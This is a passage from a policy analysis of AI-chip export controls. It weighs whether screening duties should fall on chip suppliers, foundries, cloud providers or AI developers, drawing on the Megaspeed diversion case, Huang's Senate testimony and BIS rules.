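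These filings are good evidence that restricted chips reached China, but they don't show that the chips passed through Megaspeed. If each of the 400 servers held eight GPUs, a common number, they would account for only 3,200 of the missing 50,000. Supermicro denies doing business with the linked companies, and Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a census of its GPUs.

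Accounts of the official investigation also conflict. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. In their joint statement, the Commerce and Justice Departments instead said that Commerce handed the case over to Justice, which took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June inspection. That investigation was still open in November 2026.

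Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at one of Nvidia's customers. For a gatekeeper duty, this matters because he had a conflict of interest while Nvidia was deciding whether to trust that customer. Jensen Huang told senators that Teter made the decision to stop sales and that he learned of it later. If so, he did not make that decision, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that the relationship had no influence on earlier ones. A screening law could require executives to disclose such ties to the regulator and stay out of decisions about the customer.

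### Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). In his written statement, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

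That defence depends on what Nvidia believed. A company can sincerely trust a customer because it asked too few questions, so export law treats deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public when Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. He replied that the statement "was not a lie" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

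Huang also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. His claim is probably true, though it suits Nvidia because it spreads the blame. Nvidia cannot search a distributor's warehouse, compel a bank to reveal who paid or arrest anyone. But it can report what it sees. Senator Mike Rounds asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Huang did not know. If Nvidia had been required to report this, the date would be on file, and officials could have warned other sellers that day.

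Huang told the committee about the new compliance, intelligence and board oversight posts described earlier. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced the change most likely to affect buyers. It would begin to require overseas customers to use software that tracks its chips' location. The software had previously been optional.

### Whom a higher price deters

Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones. Suppose a Chinese company wants 20,000 accelerators that sell legally for $30,000 each:

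- Legal price: 20,000 × $30,000 = $600 million
- Smuggling premium of 50%: $300 million
- Total: $900 million

Actual resale premiums vary. Epoch AI lists one group of chips worth $180 million that reportedly resold for $230 million, a 28% premium, and another worth $50 million that resold for $103 million, a 106% premium.

A start-up that had raised $600 million for 20,000 accelerators could buy only 13,333 if a 50% premium added $300 million to the price. If the company's computing power would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, losing a third of it would set the company back about four months. A 100% premium would halve the number of chips it could buy and set it back about seven months.

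Higher prices are less likely to deter large internet companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, eight times the premium in the example. A military buyer may care even less about the cost. A big company may worry more about losing a warranty, a foreign bank loan or its remaining legal supply.

A careless American developer would rarely have to pay a smuggling premium. It could buy from another supplier or rent chips, and if the law closed both routes, it would struggle to hide 20,000 illegal accelerators from its auditors, lenders and employees. A safety duty could therefore deter such a developer more than it deters a Chinese one, but through the threat of exposure and prosecution rather than the smuggling premium.

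The premium also gives people a financial incentive to break the law. The $300 million in the example exceeded BIS's entire annual budget, which was $191 million when CNAS published its estimate. The researchers calculated that three reported smuggling cases had probably earned about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement. Stricter screening without more investigators could increase smugglers' profits faster than their risk of being caught.

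### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese developer that can rent chips abroad does not need to buy them from smugglers. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Renting was generally legal, so the companies did not have to hide it.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that American companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, of which about nine million were commercially available to rent. That is almost 14 times Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. The nine million were available to customers anywhere, so Chinese companies must have rented fewer, but the figure shows how large an alternative to smuggling the rental market was.

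Remote access is especially hard to control through a duty on suppliers because buyers can provide it without deceiving the supplier. A data-centre owner can pass all of Nvidia's checks, keep every chip where it said it would, and still rent the chips to a developer that Nvidia would have refused to sell to. BIS called its November 2026 rule on such rentals a "logical extension" of its controls on exports to Chinese companies (*US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026)).

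Nanos and colleagues point out that the rule still allows Chinese companies to build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Tenants below the computing limit also need no licence, though linked data centres are counted together towards that limit.

Even so, the new restrictions seem to have had an effect within weeks. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. According to a summary in The Business Times, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to at least 12 if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Moonshot has a reason to sound alarmed while officials can still change the rule, but its forecast suggests that domestic chips are not yet an adequate replacement.

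Restricting rentals can also push users back towards smuggling. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million as Nvidia limited its cloud customers' business with China. Chips that Southeast Asian operators now want to sell may add to the black-market supply. These resales need not involve Nvidia, so a rule would have to cover every later transfer to reach them.

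Checks on new orders do not take away chips that buyers already have. According to Epoch AI, China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These chips will matter less as newer ones arrive.

### Do controls help Huawei?

A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips may end up funding a rival's efforts to improve its chips. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may be helping Huawei and another chip designer, Cambricon, in a way that subsidies could not. This is plausible because some Chinese developers who would once have written their software for Nvidia's CUDA platform now have to make it work on Huawei's chips, which gives Huawei revenue, bug reports and customers who would find it costly to switch back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues more broadly that America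 benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology.

Huawei's output has been small by Nvidia's standards. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls and may have given too low a figure. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. A 910C is less powerful than an H100, so even the 2026 plan would equal fewer than 600,000 H100s. Smugglers alone may have brought the equivalent of 480,000 H100s into China in 2025.

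Huawei was probably held back by manufacturing capacity rather than demand. If a company already sells every chip it can make, another buyer who can't get Nvidia's chips raises its prices and profits but not its output that year. The profits can pay for new factories, so controls on Nvidia's chips could still speed up Huawei's expansion in the long run. How much depends on whether Huawei's manufacturers can get the machines they need, which separate American controls restrict.

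China's own limits on H20 and H200 imports, described earlier, make it hard to isolate the effect of American controls. Chinese officials were willing to protect domestic suppliers even when American law let Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, so Huawei would probably have gained some of its new customers even without American controls.

Evidence from AI models suggests that Chinese developers have been slow to switch to domestic chips. CNAS counted 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose training hardware was public. Only two had used Chinese chips. That count is old for such a fast-moving industry, and Huawei has expanded since. But Chinese buyers were willing to pay large premiums for smuggled Nvidia chips, which suggests that they still considered the domestic ones worse, too scarce or both.

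The risk that a safety duty will drive buyers to another supplier depends on the buyer. An American developer is unlikely to move to Huawei to avoid testing its models, and it could not avoid the duty by switching to AMD or Google if the duty covered them too. A developer in a country on good terms with both the United States and China could realistically buy from either, and strict conditions might push it towards a supplier that imposed none.

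### Why a leaky duty can still be worth having

Defenders of supplier duties can accept that determined buyers get round them, because they need only show that evasion costs money, takes time and leaves traces. The premiums are evidence of the cost, and Moonshot's forecast is evidence of the delay. The traces include manufacturers' records of serial numbers, which let reporters identify servers in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs something like know-your-customer checks even to learn how China uses computing power and gets round existing policies.

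Traces help only if somebody acts on them. American officials were suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to it in mid-2025, but hardware kept arriving afterwards. Much of the useful information was scattered among customs offices, server makers, Nvidia and BIS.

In the earlier screening model, checks had to prevent 63% of diversions to be worth their cost. That model treated each diversion as either stopped or successful, but delay also has value if the harm depends on the buyer's share of the world's computing power. If the world total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a chip that arrives a year late gives its buyer only 30% of the share it would have given on time. Delaying every diversion by a year would therefore remove about 70% of the harm, enough to justify the checks even if every diversion eventually succeeded. A four-month delay would remove only a third of the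 harm, which is less than the 63% needed.

This reasoning suits an export official who wants to keep a rival behind. It is much weaker if the danger comes from reaching a fixed amount of computing power, such as enough to train a model that can help design a biological weapon, because a chip that arrives late still counts towards that amount.

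## Whether the duty belongs with factories, clouds or AI developers instead

Most ways to evade a supplier's checks arise after the sale, when another company has the chips. Lawmakers could instead place the duty on the foundry that makes the chips, the compute provider that rents them out, or the developer that trains AI models on them.

| Who has the duty | How few firms there are | What they can see | What they can do after delivery | What escapes |
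|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | TSMC makes nearly all accelerators | The quantity, the direct customer and part of the design | Refuse the next order | Chips from other factories, misdescribed designs, all later use |
| Supplier | Five designers account for nearly all supply | The buyer, the order and sometimes the site | Withhold new chips, parts and support | Rentals, resales and chips it keeps for itself |
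| Compute provider | Five big companies own 71% of computing power, but there are many small providers | Who rents, how much, and roughly what kind of work | Cut off a tenant at once | Work split between providers, and providers beyond the law's reach |
| AI developer | Few companies train the largest models | The model, its training and its test results | Stop training or withdraw the model | Developers that hide, lie or work abroad |

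Developers look like the best choice on the first three questions, since they are few, know the most and can act at any time. But they have the strongest reason to hide bad news about their own models, so a government may want another company to check their claims.

### What a foundry can check

The main case for foundry duties rests on orders placed through a front company. John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on China, wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of dies (pieces of silicon before packaging) for its Ascend accelerators from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026)). TSMC would have needed a licence to make these dies for Huawei, but the front company, Sophgo, placed the orders.

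BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule that followed, explains why a foundry often can't notice this even though it has the design. A chip's performance is hard to judge from a design file, and the customer's contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. The customer can also have the silicon packaged elsewhere, where the foundry can't see it. A die with 25 billion transistors is below the rule's limit of 30 billion, but another factory could join two of them into a chip with 50 billion.

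BIS therefore stopped relying on the customer's description. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with 16-nanometre technology or anything more advanced, the rule presumes that the chip is an accelerator for data centres and needs a licence. That would also catch phone processors and many other harmless chips, so the rule allows companies to overcome the presumption in several ways:

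- **Approved designer:** American officials have vetted the company that designed the chip. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple.
- **Authorised designer:** the company is based in Taiwan or a country that cooperates on export controls, and has no Chinese parent. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter along with the chips it sold.
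- **Transistor count:** the foundry packages the chip itself, or one of 24 approved companies does, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Chip designers were originally due to lose authorised status on 13 April 2026 unless they applied for approval, in which case they would have kept it for only 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications.

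BIS sensibly gave foundries the reporting duty because only a few can make such chips, and they can help verify a much larger number of designers. The rule also requires foundries to report things they can measure. A foundry knows which technology it used, and it can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors per square millimetre.

For over a year, it was unclear whether the rule still applied, because it relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar warned that foundries might now feel free to ship advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks, though many companies seemed to be following the rule anyway.

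BIS's November 2026 rule removed most of the doubt. It kept the foundry presumption and left designers in countries that need a licence for advanced chips with fewer ways to overcome it. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which cites unnamed sources, TSMC will halt some Chinese orders for 16-nanometre and smaller chips unless customers get American licences. Most Chinese designers would then have to use older 28- and 40-nanometre technology.

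These checks can stop an order that hides Huawei's involvement, but they don't prevent careless AI development. Nvidia is an approved designer, so TSMC can fill its orders without knowing who will use the chips to train a model.

### Why a cloud can stop what a seller cannot

A compute provider keeps the accelerators in its own building and gives customers only a login, so it can measure how much they use and withdraw access within minutes. A chip seller, by contrast, no longer has the hardware after the sale.

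Heim and Egan's 2023 submission to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, made this comparison. Nvidia's location software has since improved what sellers can see, but Nvidia says it cannot switch a chip off.

In a longer proposal, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out how screening by clouds could work:

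1. The government sets a threshold for the total number of operations a customer uses. It could start at about the amount used to train GPT-4, and the government would review it regularly.
2. The provider tracks each customer's use, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before the customer crosses the threshold, the provider identifies its directors and real owners and asks what the computing is for.
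4. The provider reports customers that match a high-risk profile, such as those with unexplained funding.
5. The government can order the provider to pause or end the service.

The tracking is fairly easy because clouds already bill by the chip-hour. Under the earlier assumptions, a B200 performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, would take about 31 million chip-hours. A tenant that rented all 7,200 of the Malaysian compute provider's accelerators would need 179 days to reach that threshold, and the warnings would come on days 89 and 143. The provider would probably start its checks much earlier, because a tenant would have to negotiate a contract before renting that many accelerators.

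The tenant could avoid the warnings by renting 720 accelerators from each of ten providers, each of which would see only a tenth of the total. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that some experts thought a threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch this. More universities and start-ups would then face checks, and providers might have to compare payment details and usage patterns across accounts.

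Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about customers near the threshold, perhaps with a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on more than one provider's list, though they note that antitrust law might restrict this. They also point out that splitting a training run across providers is inconvenient because developers prefer one large, well-connected cluster. This obstacle is weakening as developers get better at spreading a run over several sites.

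In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a broader role for cloud providers, which would protect models from theft, keep records of use, verify what customers tell them, and restrict customers that break the rules. They compare this role to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities and must sometimes refuse to let them board.

They think providers could probably distinguish training from the use of a finished model without reading the customer's data. But a provider could not confirm that a developer had run a particular safety test without access to the developer's code and data. Providers are therefore much better at finding a large training run than at judging whether the developer is careless, for which they would have to rely on a certificate from someone else.

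A cloud provider's power to cut off a tenant is also limited, because the developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it at another provider. Some providers will be reluctant to act at all. Oracle, for example, would put a $300 billion contract at risk by cutting off OpenAI.

Egan and Heim's history of bank screening suggests that penalties would affect compliance. Few American banks met their reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, when regulators were not enforcing them. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

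### American rules for clouds

The United States has twice started to regulate access to cloud computing but finished neither attempt. In January 2021 President Trump told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting servers anonymously. President Biden's 2023 executive order added a duty to report foreign customers that trained very large models. Commerce proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. A year later Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the main basis for the training reports. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

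The proposal would have done little about careless American developers, because it covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers that use enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

The second attempt is the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on foreign customers' remote access that the House passed in January. The Senate does not appear to have passed it, and it is not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence bill.

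The November 2026 rule partly overlaps with this by regulating chips sent to data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that it also applies when a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after the chips are delivered, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale. A data centre in Virginia is harder to cover because its chips may never have left the country. Tang and Tran think the act could give BIS a clearer legal basis for controlling foreign access to such sites.

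### What developers already have to do

Frontier-AI laws regulate careless development directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

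Both laws depend heavily on what developers disclose. A duty on suppliers would add a rough independent check, because regulators could question a developer that reported no large models but had bought 100,000 accelerators. The threat of losing their chip supply would probably also deter developers much more than California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is roughly the price of 30 B200s. But lawmakers could instead raise the fine, which would be simpler than requiring Nvidia to cut off its customers.

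### Companies that train on their own chips

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, so a duty on chip sales to AI developers would not cover that training. With 100,000 seventh-generation TPUs, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days without having to pass a supplier's checks.

Broadcom sells the finished TPUs to Google, so a law could define Broadcom as the supplier. But Broadcom would then be vetting the company that designed the chips and hired it to build them. Google could also avoid the vetting by ordering directly from TSMC.

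Factory-level rules could cover these chips, but the current rule largely exempts them. TSMC does not have to include approved designers in its quarterly reports, and BIS's first list of approved designers included Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla. The exemption makes sense for export controls, because these companies are unlikely to be fronts for Huawei. In a safety rule, however, it would exclude some of the companies best able to train very large models.

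Lawmakers could cover in-house chips by attaching the duty to something other than a sale:

- **Production and installation:** TSMC would report how many TPUs it made, and Google would report where it put them. Officials would learn how much computing power Google had, but not what it was doing with it.
- **Use:** Google would have to keep the same records of its own training runs as it keeps for cloud customers. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. Egan and Heim think this would probably require new legal authority.
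- **Development:** Google would have to test its models whatever chips it trained them on.

Placing the duty on AI developers is the simplest option, because it applies equally to companies that buy chips, rent them or design their own. Records of chip use would help officials check whether Google, which designs its own, was complying. But one part of Google would be supervising another, so an outside auditor would have to examine the records. TSMC's production figures would give the auditor a chip total that Google could not easily change.

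A duty that applied only to sales would give rich developers another reason to design their own chips. Smaller developers could not afford to do the same, so they would face checks that their largest competitors avoided.

### Selling only to clouds that screen their users

The duties could also be combined, with suppliers allowed to sell large numbers of accelerators only to compute providers that screen their users. If the limit were 500 accelerators, the Malaysian company would need a certificate from a public authority before ordering its 7,200. To get one, it would have to show that it could identify large tenants and record their use. Nvidia would look up the certificate. A tenant planning a very large training run would then have to show the Malaysian company that it met the testing rules for developers. If the company stopped screening, the authority would withdraw its certificate,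 and every supplier would have to refuse its next order.

This approach uses the supplier's market power without requiring the supplier to judge anyone's AI models. The November rule already works partly this way, since exporters, foreign foundries and data centres must all investigate their customers, though not their customers' safety testing.

Checks by both Nvidia and the clouds provide less protection than they seem to, because a forbidden user has to defeat only one of them. Suppose Nvidia catches 60% of front companies posing as clouds, and honest clouds catch 80% of forbidden tenants. If every forbidden user had to pass both checks, only 8% would get through. But a user who tries to rent from an honest cloud faces only that cloud's check and gets in 20% of the time, while one who sets up a fake cloud faces only Nvidia's check and succeeds 40% of the time. Forbidden users would therefore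 choose the fake cloud, and improving the honest clouds' checks would make no difference.

The supplier's role matters most for clouds in other countries. The United States could license a data centre in Virginia and fine its owner without Nvidia's help. It has much less power over a Malaysian company, apart from its control over the company's chip supply. Egan and Heim recognise that the American government could enforce cloud screening abroad by threatening to withhold chips, though they would start with diplomacy.

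Heim and colleagues expect cloud screening to have a limited effect on competition, because it would apply to large providers and to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. That is plausible for checks on tenants, but a certificate is a bigger obstacle, because a new cloud would need it before its first large order, when it has no record of screening tenants. A university or developer that wanted more than 500 accelerators for its own use would also have to qualify as if it were a cloud.

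A provisional certificate could make this easier. The Malaysian company could buy ten racks, take on its first tenants, and receive the other 90 after an inspection. If it turned out to be a front, it would have obtained 720 accelerators instead of 7,200.
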